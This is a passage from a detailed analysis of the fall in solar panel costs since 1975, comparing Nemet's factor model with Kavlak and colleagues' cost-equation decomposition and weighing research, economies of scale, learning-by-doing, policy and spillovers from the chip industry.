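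Yield affects the cost per watt in the same way as efficiency, since a factory that discards fewer cells gets more watts from the same spending. To calculate the effect of polysilicon, Nemet multiplied the change in its price by the grams used per watt, and the change in grams per watt by the price. Larger wafers save money only on steps that cost the same whatever the wafer's size, such as testing a cell. He put those steps at 4% of the cost of a panel. He also assumed that a polycrystalline panel costs 90% as much as a single-crystal one.

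His results for 1980 to 2001, in 2002 dollars:

| Factor | 1980 | 2001 | Change in cost per watt | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant size (yearly output) | 125 kilowatts | 14 megawatts | −$9.22 | 43% |
| Module efficiency | 8.0% | 13.5% | −$6.50 | 30% |
| Polysilicon price per kg | $131 | $25 | −$2.69 | 12% |
| Wafer size | 45 cm² | 180 cm² | −$0.67 | 3% |
| Silicon per watt | 28 g | 18 g | −$0.59 | 3% |
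| Yield | 82% | 92% | −$0.43 | 2% |
| Polycrystalline share | 0% | 50% | −$0.38 | 2% |
| Unexplained | | | −$1.14 | 5% |

Nemet's 43% comes mostly from two numbers, the 112-fold growth in plant size and the scaling exponent of −0.18. Since $112^{-0.18}$ is 0.43, larger plants alone would have reduced the cost to 0.43 times its starting level. The actual cost fell to about a seventh of that level. On a logarithmic scale, the first fall is 44% as large as the second. Nemet's figure is close to that ratio because he applies each year's saving to that year's cost.

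The estimate therefore depends heavily on the exponent. The studies of solar factories that Nemet lists give values from 0.07 to 0.20. By the same shortcut, plant size would account for 17% of the fall at the bottom of that range and 48% at the top. Nemet defends a value near the top because those studies look ahead to plants of 100 megawatts or more, and the much smaller plants of the 1980s probably had more to gain from growing. When he varied the model's inputs within their uncertainty, the change in efficiency, the change in plant size and the exponent affected the results most. He concluded that efficiency and plant size were important under any reasonable assumptions, the price of silicon was moderately important, and the other four factors were minor.

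### Why the model fails before 1980

The model does much worse over the full period from 1975 to 2001. The price fell by about $70 a watt, and the seven factors explain $42 of that, just under 60%. Nearly all of the unexplained $28 comes from 1975 to 1979, when the price fell by two thirds, or almost $49, and the factors explain less than $22 of the drop.

Nemet attributes the gap to a shift in the market from satellites to uses on the ground. Satellites accounted for 96% of the market in 1974. By 1979, ground uses, such as powering remote telephone equipment and marine buoys, made up 64%. Satellite panels cost 2.5 times as much per watt as ground panels in 1974 and 2.2 times as much in 1979. The shift would have lowered the average price by about 40% even if the price of ground panels had not changed. Nemet estimates that the shift explains about $22 of the gap.

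Satellite panels were expensive partly because they were better. A rocket has little room, so a satellite needs as many watts as possible from each square metre. Makers of ground panels could use the whole wafer, including the edges, where defects are common, and could polish the glass chemically instead of grinding it to an optical finish. The earliest ground panels even used cells that had failed inspection for space. Ground panels also didn't have to last as long. The Vanguard satellite programme required 20 years of maintenance-free operation, while a study by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that ground panels of the mid-1970s lasted between six months and two years.

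Part of the difference was probably profit. Launching a satellite costs so much that the price of its panels hardly matters to the buyer, so manufacturers can charge more. Nemet's data are prices, so a fall in the profit margin looks like a fall in cost. Competition also increased. Only two US firms sold ground panels in 1975, but dozens of firms were in the business by 1983. A wider range of customers also let manufacturers replace custom designs, such as the panels for the Skylab space station, with standard products in much larger volumes.

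Nemet couldn't say how much of the price difference came from quality and how much from margins. Either way, an experience curve fitted to prices from 1975 onward includes the effect of the shift from satellite to ground use as if it were progress in making panels. This shift probably contributed to the steep early curve that misled forecasters in the 1970s.

The cost per watt does not reflect the longer warranties that manufacturers offered after 1980. One leading manufacturer offered a five-year warranty until the mid-1980s, then 10 years from 1987, 20 from 1993 and 25 from 1999.

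### One equation for the whole cost

Nemet calculated the effect of each factor separately, and his method does not prevent those effects from overlapping. For example, he measured silicon use in grams per watt, which can fall because wafers become thinner or because each wafer produces more watts. He had already credited efficiency with its full effect on cost, so he counted the part of the silicon saving that came from efficiency twice.

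Kavlak and colleagues avoid this by writing one equation for the cost of a panel before they attribute anything to anything:

$$C = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma A \eta y}\left[A v \rho\, p_s + cA + p_0\left(\frac{K}{K_0}\right)^{-b}\right]$$

The bracket is the cost of making one cell, including its share of the glass, frame and assembly. The fraction in front converts it to cost per usable watt.

In 1980, for example, a typical wafer had an area $A$ of 90 square centimetres. Standard sunlight, $\sigma$, delivers 0.1 watts to each square centimetre, and panel efficiency $\eta$ was 8%. Panel efficiency counts the gaps between cells, so the equation divides by $\alpha$, the fraction of the panel that cells cover, which is about 0.9. One cell therefore produced $0.1 \times 90 \times 0.08 / 0.9$, or 0.8 watts. The yield $y$ was 75%, so each cell a factory started added an average of 0.6 watts to the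 panels it could sell.

The first term in the bracket is the cost of silicon. The wafer was 0.05 centimetres thick, but only 20% of the silicon used ended up in wafers. The rest became sawdust or was left as scrap in the crucible. Dividing the thickness by 20% gives $v$, the silicon consumed per unit of wafer area, equivalent to a slab 0.25 centimetres thick. With a density $\rho$ of 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, one cell took about 52 grams. At a polysilicon price $p_s$ of $126 a kilogram, that cost $6.60, or about $11 for each usable watt. Kavlak and colleagues get $10.88 using unrounded inputs.

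The second term covers every other material, such as glass, aluminium, silver paste, and the wire and slurry for sawing. Kavlak and colleagues assume these costs are proportional to area, at $c$ dollars per square centimetre. That isn't quite right for a frame, whose cost depends on the perimeter, or for a junction box, which costs the same on any panel, but they had no data for a more accurate model.

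The third term covers electricity, labour, maintenance and the depreciation of buildings and machines. $K$ is the number of modules a plant makes in a year, and $K_0$ is the number for a reference plant of 1,000 megawatts. These items would cost $p_0$ per cell in the reference plant. The exponent $b$ is 0.27, so doubling a plant's output cuts this part of the cost per cell by 17%.

| Part of the cost, 2015 dollars per watt | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
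|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 10.88 (37%) | 0.56 (14%) | 0.14 (14%) |
| Other materials | 9.17 (32%) | 1.19 (29%) | 0.56 (51%) |
| Costs that depend on plant size | 9.01 (31%) | 2.33 (57%) | 0.38 (35%) |
| Total | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |

Kavlak and colleagues observed less of this than the table suggests. They took the total cost from surveys and the share spent on materials, including silicon, from earlier studies: 69% in 1980, 43% in 2001 (from a study published in 1997) and 65% in 2012. They subtracted the cost of silicon from the cost of materials to get $c$. For 1980 and 2001, they chose $p_0$ to match the remaining costs. The equation therefore reproduces the total by construction, with any error absorbed into $c$ or $p_0$, so the absence of an unexplained remainder isn't evidence that the model is right.

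### Dividing a saving among causes that multiply

Even with a correct equation, it is unclear how much of a cost decline to attribute to each variable, because the variables multiply one another. Kavlak and colleagues illustrate their method with a hypothetical technology, part of whose cost is a quantity times a price. The quantity falls from 10 to 5 and the price from $5 to $1, so this part of the cost falls from $50 to $5. If the quantity falls first, that saves $25, and the lower price then saves $20. If the price falls first, that saves $40, and the lower quantity then saves only $5. The drop in quantity could therefore account for anywhere from $5 to $25 of the $45 saved.

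Their solution treats both changes as happening gradually and together. In calculus, the credit due to one variable is the sum of all the small savings it makes along the way, each valued at the cost prevailing at that moment. Data exist only for the start and end of each period, so they replace the changing cost with one representative value for each part of the cost:

$$\tilde C_i = \frac{C_i^{\text{end}} - C_i^{\text{start}}}{\ln C_i^{\text{end}} - \ln C_i^{\text{start}}}$$

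This is the logarithmic mean, which lies between the geometric and the arithmetic mean. The credit due to variable $z$ is then

$$\Delta C_z = \sum_i \tilde C_i \,\ln\frac{g_{iz}(\text{end})}{g_{iz}(\text{start})}$$

where $g_{iz}$ is the factor by which the variable multiplies part $i$ of the cost. In the invented example the representative cost is 45 divided by the logarithm of 10, or $19.54. The quantity gets $19.54 \times \ln 2$, which is $13.50, and the price gets the other $31.50. The credits always add up to the whole saving, which is the reason for choosing this mean over the others.

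For solar panels between 1980 and 2001, the representative costs are $3.48 for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for the costs that depend on plant size. Efficiency divides all three, so its credit is

$$(3.48 + 3.91 + 4.94) \times \ln\frac{13}{8} = 12.33 \times 0.486 \approx \$5.99$$

With unrounded inputs Kavlak and colleagues get $5.96, which is 24% of the $24.99 fall.

Plant size affects only the third part. The typical plant made about 17,200 modules in 1980 and 80,900 in 2001, so plant size accounts for $4.94 \times 0.27 \times \ln(80{,}900/17{,}200)$, or $2.07, which is 8% of the fall in those years. Between 2001 and 2012 the representative cost of this part was only $1.08, but plants grew 41-fold, to 3.35 million modules a year. Plant size therefore accounts for $1.08 \times 0.27 \times \ln 41.4$, which is also about $1.08, or 36% of that period's total fall of $3.00.

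| Variable | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Saving 1980–2001 | Saving 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | $5.96 (24%) | $0.35 (12%) |
| Non-silicon materials, cost per area | | | | $5.51 (22%) | $0.44 (14%) |
| Polysilicon price per kg | $126 | $36 | $26 | $4.38 (18%) | $0.10 (3%) |
| Silicon consumed, as a thickness | 0.25 cm | 0.086 cm | 0.04 cm | $3.80 (15%) | $0.23 (8%) |
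| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 156 cm² | 243 cm² | $2.71 (11%) | $0.48 (16%) |
| Plant size, modules a year | 17,200 | 80,900 | 3,350,000 | $2.07 (8%) | $1.08 (36%) |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% | $1.73 (7%) | $0.21 (7%) |
| Other plant costs ($p_0$) | | | | −$1.18 (−5%) | $0.12 (4%) |
| Total | | | | $24.99 | $3.00 |

No variable dominates over the whole period, and Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this may be why the cost fell so steadily. In the first 21 years, the savings came mostly from better cells and from using less material or cheaper material. After 2001, plant size grew proportionally much faster, while efficiency improved more slowly.

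The negative entry for $p_0$ means that labour, power and equipment for one cell would have cost about 27% more in 2001 than in 1980 in a plant of the same size. Kavlak and colleagues advise caution with this variable because it absorbs the errors in everything else. One possible reason for the rise is that the equation treats these costs as independent of wafer size. If larger wafers did cost more to process, the equation overstates the savings from wafer area and correspondingly overstates the rise in $p_0$.

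Some of the inputs are rough. The 1980 module cost of $29.07 is the average of two estimates, $22 and $36, and the three estimates of the 1980 polysilicon price are $66, $150 and $162. Kavlak and colleagues varied every input by up to 20% and found the results most sensitive to efficiency, wafer area and the share of materials in total cost. If efficiency improved a little less than they assume, non-silicon materials replace it as the largest source of savings in the first period.

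The exponent of 0.27 is less certain than a 20% test implies. It is the midpoint of a range from 0.14 to 0.41, which comes from a 1997 study comparing a 10-megawatt plant with a hypothetical 100-megawatt one. With the ends of that range, the same formula attributes between 19% and 55% of the fall in cost from 2001 to 2012 to plant size. Plant size in 2012 is also uncertain. Kavlak and colleagues use 1,000 megawatts, a round number close to the average of eleven large companies, but another source puts the global average at 400. Using 400 lowers plant size's share from 36% to about 27%.

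### Why plant size gets 43% in one model and 8% in the other

Both models cover 1980 to 2001, and both have the cost falling about sevenfold. (Kavlak and colleagues quote Nemet's figure for plant size as 46%, but his results give 43%.) They list several differences between the two calculations, and there is another in the data. Changing Nemet's assumptions to theirs one at a time, with the logarithmic shortcut used above, shows roughly how much each difference matters:

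| Assumption changed | Share of the fall credited to plant size |
|---|---|
| None (Nemet's calculation) | 43% |
| The typical 1980 plant made 1 megawatt a year instead of 0.125 | 24% |
| Plant size is a number of modules instead of a number of watts | 14% |
| Scale lowers only non-material costs, about 40% of the total | 6% |
| The exponent is 0.27 instead of 0.18 | 8.5% |

The size of each step depends somewhat on the order, but no single assumption is responsible. Nemet's exponent is lower, which by itself would attribute less of the cost decline to plant size. However, he applies it to the whole cost of the panel, including the glass and silicon, and this more than offsets the lower exponent.

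Counting panels instead of watts avoids crediting scale with part of the gain from efficiency, since a plant whose cells become more efficient produces more watts without getting larger. Between 1980 and 2001, a typical plant's output rose 13-fold in watts but only 4.7-fold in panels, because each panel produced 2.8 times as much power. However, some of that extra power came from larger wafers, which probably require bigger machines, so the plant's physical size may have grown more than 4.7-fold.

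Sources conflict on the size of a plant in 1980. Nemet uses 125 kilowatts, the average yearly output of a plant. One of the two sources behind the 1-megawatt figure gives it as a global average, but the other describes it as the capacity of a large plant, which would make the typical one smaller. Putting Nemet's figure into the equation of Kavlak and colleagues, with nothing else changed, raises the share for plant size from 8% to about 19% and makes the unexplained rise in $p_0$ much larger. Within that later model, any share between about 8% and 20% is defensible for those years.

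The most serious omission in Nemet's model is materials other than silicon, which he left out because he believed they cost orders of magnitude less than silicon. According to Kavlak and colleagues, they cost $9.17 a watt in 1980, not far below the $10.88 for silicon, and were the second-largest source of savings up to 2001. Adding those savings to Nemet's factors would bring the total to several dollars more than the actual fall. His small unexplained remainder for 1980 to 2001 is therefore weaker evidence for his model than it seems. Some of the savings he credits to larger plants probably came from cheaper glass, paste and framing.

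Silicon's price and use together account for 33% of the fall in cost in Kavlak and colleagues' later model, compared with 15% in Nemet's. Nemet's figure of 28 grams of silicon a watt in 1980 appears to cover only the wafer and the dust from sawing it. Kavlak and colleagues also count the scrap left in the crucible, and their inputs imply about 87 grams per usable watt. Starting from a higher figure makes the estimated savings from cheaper silicon and less waste larger.

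### The silicon shortage and the regression result

Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 3% of the fall in cost between 2001 and 2012 to the price of polysilicon. In Pillai's regression for 2005 to 2012, that price accounts for 7.0 points of a 20.9% yearly decline, or about a third. The difference comes partly from a silicon shortage that lasted from 2005 to 2008. Pillai's data begin as the shortage was starting, while Kavlak and colleagues compare a year before it with a year after it.

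The solar industry outgrew the supply of silicon that chip makers rejected, and around 2006 it overtook the chip industry as a buyer of polysilicon. Existing plants could not keep up with demand, and polysilicon prices surged between 2005 and 2008. The firms in Pillai's sample used 9.1 grams of polysilicon per watt in 2006, so each $100 increase in the price of a kilogram added 91 cents to the cost of a watt, when their average panel cost between $3.30 and $3.70 a watt.

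Producers responded by building capacity, much of which opened after the shortage had ended. Polysilicon prices fell steeply in 2011. An analyst cited in pv magazine's *Polysilicon prices continue to drop for solar* (2012) expected the decline to continue through 2013 as new entrants started production and established suppliers completed expansions planned during the boom. He predicted that cheaper polysilicon and better efficiency would together cut module costs by about 20 cents a watt in 2012. By 2012, about 90% of the world's polysilicon went into solar cells.

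A study that compares 2001 with 2012 misses all of this, because the silicon price was $36 a kilogram in 2001 and $26 in 2012, a decline of about 3% a year. Pillai's estimates, which start in 2005, imply a fall of nearly 8% a year. He could hardly have started earlier. Six companies (BP, Shell, Sharp, Kyocera, Sanyo and Mitsubishi) made 72% of the world's solar cells in 2001, and none of them published the costs of its solar division separately. Only around 2005 were there enough companies that made nothing but solar products and reported their accounts to investors.

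The starting date explains only part of the gap. In the engineering equation, a 1% fall in the price of polysilicon lowers the cost of a panel by 0.14% if silicon makes up 14% of that cost, as it did in both 2001 and 2012. Silicon's share was higher during the shortage, but even at 30%, Pillai's 8% yearly decline in the silicon price would lower the panel's cost by only a little over 2 points a year, well short of 7. The rest of the gap comes from the regression's implausibly high exponent on the silicon price.

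The two studies give similar estimates for efficiency, which accounts for 12% of the fall in cost in one and about 10% in the other. They differ on plant size. Pillai found no significant effect, and the upper end of his margin of error is a cost reduction of only about 5% for each doubling of plant size. The other study uses an exponent of 0.27, so doubling a plant saves 17% of the costs that depend on its size. Those costs were 57% of the total in 2001 and 35% in 2012, so doubling would cut the cost of the whole panel by 6% to 10%, above Pillai's range.

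At an exponent of 0.14, the bottom of the range from the 1997 study, doubling a plant's size saves between 3% and 5% of the total cost, which is within Pillai's margin. Plant size would then account for 19% of the fall in cost from 2001 to 2012 instead of 36%. The difference would move to $p_0$, the cost of labour, power and machines at a given plant size, which includes the effect of cheaper equipment. Pillai credits about a quarter of the decline in cost to rising industry investment, which he links to lower prices for production equipment. Factory costs fell from $2.33 to $0.38 a watt in this period. On Pillai's evidence, a good part of that fall probably came from cheaper machines and from Chinese factories with lower costs of their own, so the 36% for plant size is likely to be too high.

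### What has changed since 2012

Kavlak and colleagues also used their equation to estimate how much further changes would lower the cost from its 2012 level of $1.08 per watt. A 25% gain in efficiency would save 20%, because it spreads every cost over more watts. Making plants ten times larger would save about 16%, and cutting the cost of non-silicon materials by 25% would save about 13%. Raising yield from 95% to 100% would save only 5%. Making all the changes at once, including cheaper silicon and larger wafers, would lower the cost to 44% of its 2012 level, or about 48 cents.

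Efficiency has since improved by twice as much as they assumed. ITRPV's average panel of 2025 is about 23% efficient, compared with 15.2% in 2012. The typical 2012 panel was almost as large, at about 1.9 square metres, but produced a little under 300 watts rather than the 2025 panel's 462. Panels gained power from 1980 to 2012 by becoming both larger and more efficient, but nearly all of the gain per panel since then has come from efficiency. Mainstream Chinese panels now use a cell design called TOPCon, in which a very thin layer of oxide beneath the metal contacts reduces the loss of charge there. With every other variable held at its 2012 value, the rise in efficiency lowers the cost from $1.08 to about 71 cents.

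Plants have grown too. The 2012 figure of 1,000 megawatts a year was already out of date when Kavlak and colleagues published, since several new Chinese plants could make between 1,000 and 2,000. If the typical plant is now ten times its 2012 size, a generous assumption, the exponent of 0.27 lowers the cost further, to about 60 cents. Kavlak and colleagues expected the savings from scale to run out eventually, because a very large plant is harder to make several times larger.

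That still leaves a large gap to the spot price of 9 cents a watt at the end of 2025. Manufacturers were making little or no profit, so the price understates the long-run cost of a panel, but low margins alone can't explain the gap. The silicon in a 2012 panel cost 14 cents a watt, more than an entire panel sells for now. The other materials cost 56 cents, and the gain in efficiency brings that to about 37. Even if making a panel today costs twice its price, glass, frames, silver and the other materials must now cost less than half as much per square metre as in 2012. The most ambitious case in Kavlak and colleagues' calculations allowed for a cut of a quarter in these costs.

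## Gains from laboratories, larger factories, routine practice and other industries

An engineering cost model can show that more efficient cells made panels cheaper without identifying who improved the cells. The improvement might have come from a university laboratory, a manufacturer's research department, workers who adjusted the machines on a production line, or a chip maker solving a problem of its own. A government choosing between funding research and subsidizing sales needs to know which of these sources improved the panels.

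### From engineering variables to drivers

Kavlak and colleagues assigned each variable in their 2018 cost equation to the driver they considered mainly responsible for changing it. They put efficiency under research because national laboratories, universities and companies had developed most of the improvements to cells, and manufacturers needed further research on sealing and wiring cells to carry those gains over to finished panels. Larger wafers came from research on growing crystals and casting ingots, and lower silicon use came from development work on wire saws.

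The saving on other materials is harder to assign to one cause, because their cost depends on both the amount used and the price. Kavlak and colleagues credit research with reducing the amount, through new panel designs. They credit economies of scale with reducing the price, through bulk purchases and larger suppliers. They split the saving equally between research and economies of scale.

Kavlak and colleagues classify the fall in polysilicon's price up to 2001, when solar firms still relied on chip makers' rejects, as a spillover, which they include under "other". They count the later saving as economies of scale, because polysilicon producers had begun to build large plants for the solar industry.

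| Variable | Saving per watt, 1980–2012 | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | $6.30 | Research |
| Silicon consumed | $4.02 | Research |
| Wafer area | $3.19 | Research |
| Non-silicon materials | $5.95 | Half research, half economies of scale |
| Plant size | $3.15 | Economies of scale |
| Polysilicon price, 2001–2012 | $0.10 | Economies of scale |
| Yield | $1.95 | Learning-by-doing |
| Polysilicon price, 1980–2001 | $4.38 | Other (spillover) |
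| Labour, power and machines at a fixed plant size | −$1.06 | Other |

The research rows and half of the saving on materials account for about $16.49, or 59%, of the total fall of $27.99. Economies of scale account for $6.23, or 22%, and learning-by-doing for $1.95, or 7%. The other 12% is the saving from chip makers' spillover minus the cost increase in the last row.

The same sums for each period give a different picture:

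| Driver | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning-by-doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

Kavlak and colleagues write in their abstract that economies of scale were "approaching" research in importance after 2001. But they attribute slightly more of the cost decline to scale, $1.40 a watt against $1.28 for research, and the gap is too large to come from rounding. *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, MIT News' announcement of the study, also described scale as the largest driver over "about the last decade".

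Neither order is reliable, because most of the $1.40 comes from the estimated saving from larger factories, which is probably too high. The share from scale falls to about 38% with a typical 2012 plant of 400 megawatts, and to about 30% with the lowest published exponent for plant size. The share from research stays at 43% in both cases.

The figures for the whole period mostly reflect the years before 2001, which account for 89% of the dollar saving but only about 60% of the decline in percentage terms. Weighting the two periods by their share of the percentage decline gives research 54% of the total and economies of scale 30%.

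### How far the split depends on judgment

Kavlak and colleagues tested their assignments in a supplement by moving the three variables they found hardest to classify. The case most favourable to research gives it the whole saving on non-silicon materials. The case least favourable gives that saving to economies of scale, and also moves half of the savings from larger wafers and lower silicon use to learning-by-doing. For 1980 to 2012, the dollar amounts then divide as follows:

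| Driver | Main assignment | Most favourable to research | Least favourable to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 59% | 70% | 35% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 12% | 33% |
| Learning-by-doing | 7% | 7% | 20% |
| Other | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Research comes first in every column, and Kavlak and colleagues conclude that the ranking is robust. But research leads by only two or three points in the last column. For 2001 to 2012 alone, the assignment least favourable to research gives scale 54% and research 24%.

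The supplement doesn't cover every reasonable view. In his 2005 paper, Nemet judged that learning-by-doing strongly influenced wafer size and yield and had some influence on silicon use. In his model those three variables account for only 8% of the fall in cost, so he concluded that experience had mattered little.

Both studies therefore find a small role for learning-by-doing, but their agreement is partly a coincidence. Nemet connects three variables to learning and finds that they saved little money, while Kavlak and colleagues find that the same variables saved a lot but connect only one of them to learning. If all three were attributed to learning-by-doing at Kavlak and colleagues' dollar values, its share would be 33%, the same as that of research. That is an extreme reading, because Nemet didn't claim that learning caused the whole change in any of the three. Still, the 7% is only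 as well established as the decision to attribute wafer area and silicon use to research.

Better cost data probably couldn't show whether a gain came from research or from routine practice. If a factory that used to saw wafers 300 micrometres thick now saws them at 200, its engineers may have run trials on a spare machine, or its operators may have reduced the thickness a little each month until wafers started to break. The cost equation has the same inputs in both cases. Nemet thought that studies of individual firms and plants would give more conclusive evidence.

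### The 60% credited to market-stimulating policies

The most widely repeated result of the 2018 study is that market-stimulating policies, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, account for about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Kavlak and colleagues reason that a growing market leads firms to build larger factories, gain experience and fund their own research. They therefore add the contributions of economies of scale (22%), learning-by-doing (7%) and private research. They can't separate private from public research in their cost data, so they assume that each produced half of the 59% attributed to research, or 29.5%. The three contributions add up to 58.5%. The public half of research is the "roughly 30%" that MIT News attributed to government-funded research.

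The result changes considerably with the private share, and with the assignments of the previous table:

| Share of research gains that were private | Main assignment | Most favourable to research | Least favourable to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 19% | 53% |
| 30% | 47% | 39% | 63% |
| 50% | 59% | 53% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 67% | 77% |

Kavlak and colleagues think the top row is unlikely, because there is direct evidence that companies' research improved efficiency, wafers and the use of materials.

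They base the 50% on research budgets. Public money made up about half of the world's spending on solar research in 2014 and 2015, and about half of spending on renewable energy research between 2004 and 2015. In the United States, the public share of all energy research was 57% between 1980 and 2003. None of these figures covers solar research during the 1980s and 1990s, when most of the fall in cost happened. Using them also means assuming that a dollar of company research lowered cost as much as a dollar of public research.

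The calculation also treats all scale, learning and private research as results of policy, although some customers bought panels without any subsidy. *Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet 2012), a case study for the Global Energy Assessment, describes a series of such markets: relay stations for telephone networks, houses far from the grid, and calculators, watches and toys. These kept the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy prices had fallen and governments had lost interest in alternatives to oil. Nemet thinks solar was fortunate to have these markets, because not every technology can find unsubsidized customers while it is still expensive.

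Kavlak and colleagues credit policy with saving $16 a watt, but about $14 of that was saved before 2001. Governments did support sales in those years. Japan, for example, began subsidizing commercial uses in 1980 and ran a large rooftop programme in the 1990s. But Germany's much larger programme, like those of Spain and China, came in the 2000s. "Market growth, however it arose" would be a better label than "policy" for the early savings.

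The claim is stronger for 2001 to 2012. Scale and learning-by-doing account for 54% of the fall in cost in those years, and adding half of the contribution from research brings the total to 75%. By then the market depended on subsidies. Nemet, commenting for MIT News, called growing demand the most important driver of the preceding 15 years and attributed it to policies in Japan, Germany, Spain, California and China. A decomposition can't show whether costs would have stayed high without those policies, because that is a causal question.

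### Who broke the efficiency records

To find evidence about research without assigning variables to drivers, Nemet checked who had made each advance on a list of record laboratory efficiencies for silicon cells. Of the 16 advances since 1980, universities and government laboratories made 10, and companies that manufactured cells for sale made 6. The universities and government laboratories had produced a trivial share of all solar panels, so they could not have learned from large-scale production.

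The timing also suggests that research helped. World public spending on solar research peaked at about $370 million in 1980 and totaled about $1.5 billion in the five years before 1983. The record efficiency then rose rapidly until 1990. Nemet's 2012 case study also cites two historical surveys. Martin Green, a solar researcher at the University of New South Wales, listed the twenty most important improvements in solar cells and panels, almost all of which came between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Husmann used expert opinion and patent citations to identify 17 breakthroughs from the 1940s to the early 1990s. Most came in the same decade of heavy spending, and they included ethylene vinyl acetate, the plastic that still seals cells into panels.

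The earliest breakthroughs Husmann describes came from Bell Laboratories, Hoffman Electronics and Westinghouse, before any large public programme existed. So private research could produce major advances without a mass market to pay for it, although these companies could draw on income from their other businesses.

A count of records is only a rough guide to what made panels cheap. A record cell measures a few square centimetres and does not have to be cheap to make. Nemet says learning-by-doing may have helped turn such cells into large panels that factories can produce in volume. The count probably also overstates the role of public laboratories, because a university gains prestige by publishing a record, while a manufacturer may prefer to keep a good process secret or to work on a cheaper cell instead of a better one. Even so, firms made 6 of the 16 advances, or 38%. If the private share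 of all research gains were also 38%, the share assigned to market growth under the main assignment would be 51%.

### Tracing individual innovations

Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, looked for the inventions that changed the variables that determine solar costs. They used a cost equation for a complete rooftop system, which covers the panels, the inverter that turns their direct current into alternating current, the mounting frame, wiring, labour and permits. For each variable they searched the technical literature for innovations since 1970, defined as new ideas put to successful commercial use. They then asked solar industry experts whether the list was complete, sorted the innovations into ten types, and used papers and patents to trace the industry where each began.

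The list has 81 innovations, about half of which affected panels and the rest other parts of the system. It also has 49 causes that were not innovations, such as bulk discounts and changes in wages. The researchers acknowledge that these counts mean little, because they chose where one innovation ends and the next begins. For example, Czochralski growth, the method of pulling a single crystal out of molten silicon, is listed as one item but combines many improvements.

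Panel innovations were mostly new materials, tools and manufacturing processes, and factories adopted many of the most important ones in the 1970s and 1980s. Several came from chip making, including Czochralski growth of silicon crystals, the deposition of thin coatings from an electrically charged gas, and the furnaces that diffuse impurities into a wafer to form the electrical junction. Others came from metalworking, electronics and the oil industry. The solar industry developed some itself, such as cutting cells in half to reduce electrical losses.

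Borrowing techniques from other industries saved solar manufacturers only part of the cost of developing them, because the techniques rarely worked unchanged. Manufacturers took screen printing, which presses metal paste onto the cell in thin strips, from makers of electronic circuits. Most of the pastes available in the 1970s and 1980s did not suit a silicon surface, so the solar industry had to develop its own. Lens makers already knew how to stop glass reflecting light, but their coatings had never had to survive decades of weather.

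The 2025 study lists learning-by-doing as a cause for several variables, but mainly on the assumption that repetition leads to improvement, and it notes that the effect is difficult to prove with data. Small adjustments to a production line, unlike innovations, usually leave no patent or paper behind, so a history written from documents will tend to understate them.

### One machine, several drivers

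The wire saw is an example of how the drivers overlap. Older factories cut wafers one at a time with a ring-shaped blade that had its cutting edge on the inside. A wire saw cuts many wafers at once by drawing a long, fine wire through the silicon along with an abrasive. According to Nemet's case study, the technique came from radial tyre manufacturing.

Kavlak and colleagues used a cost equation to estimate how much the wire saw would have saved a typical factory of about 1980. The saw cut the silicon needed for each wafer by 44%, which would have saved $4.66 a watt, and raised the factory's output by 30%, which would have saved another $0.62. Together, these savings would have lowered the cost of a panel from $29 a watt to about $24.

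The $4.66 is larger than the $3.80 that the 2018 decomposition attributes to all reductions in silicon use between 1980 and 2001. Both figures can be correct, because the wire saw calculation values the silicon at its high 1980 price, while the decomposition spreads the saving over two decades in which silicon was getting cheaper anyway. On that second basis, a 44% cut in silicon use is worth about $2. Estimates from studies of single inventions will therefore tend to add up to more than the whole decline.

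The full saving took time. Early wire saws cut thinner wafers slowly, and these wafers broke more often in later steps. The wire and slurry also cost more than the supplies for the older saw until the mid-1990s. Manufacturers reduced these problems by adjusting settings such as the speed and tension of the wire and the composition of the slurry.

This machine's contribution is hard to assign to a single cause. It came from another industry, and adapting it to silicon took research. Some of its value came from higher output per factory. The years of adjustment could count as research or as learning-by-doing, depending on whether engineers ran experiments or operators learned from ordinary production. The 2018 study attributes all of the saving in silicon to research.

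The 2025 study roughly breaks down the fall in the cost of non-silicon materials between 2010 and 2018. The largest contributors were bulk discounts and the clustering of suppliers near factories, neither of which is an innovation. This is weak evidence, because the researchers divided each saving equally among its possible causes and present the exercise as a demonstration of method. Still, it suggests that crediting research with half of the later saving on materials may be too generous.

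### How much came from other industries

In their 2018 study, Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry caused at most 23% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. They added up the contributions of the variables that these developments had affected. The price of polysilicon contributed 16 percentage points and wafer area 11. The cost of labour, power and machines at a fixed plant size rose, which subtracted 4 points.

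The 23% is too low for an upper bound. It was calculated by subtracting a cost that rose from two savings, but that increase doesn't make the savings any less dependent on outsiders. Without the subtraction, the total is 27%. The 23% also leaves out savings from using less silicon, although Kavlak and colleagues mention that wire sawing came from other industries. Including those savings brings the total to 42%. Some efficiency gains also relied on chip makers' techniques, so even 42% isn't a strict upper bound.

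The true figure is probably well below that, because the solar industry did much of the work on thinner wafers and larger ingots itself. The part most clearly due to chip makers is the fall in the price of polysilicon up to 2001, which saved $4.38 a watt, or about 16% of the whole decline. That amount is also uncertain, because it depends on the disputed polysilicon price of 1980. The saving ranges from about $1.30 with the lowest estimate of that price to about $6.30 with the highest.

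These gains make it harder to choose between funding research and subsidizing sales. Neither would have paid for the chip industry's polysilicon plants, which would have existed anyway. But cheap silicon and machines from other industries were useful only to a solar industry large enough to adapt them. Kavlak and colleagues therefore argue in the 2025 paper that policies that expanded the solar market may have been especially important.

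### Why installation improved more slowly

Most of the cost of a solar plant now lies outside the panel, and those costs have changed differently from the cost of the panel itself. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) separates the physical features of a solar system from "soft technology", the processes of designing, permitting and installing it. Typical soft features are the hours a task takes and the fee for a permit.

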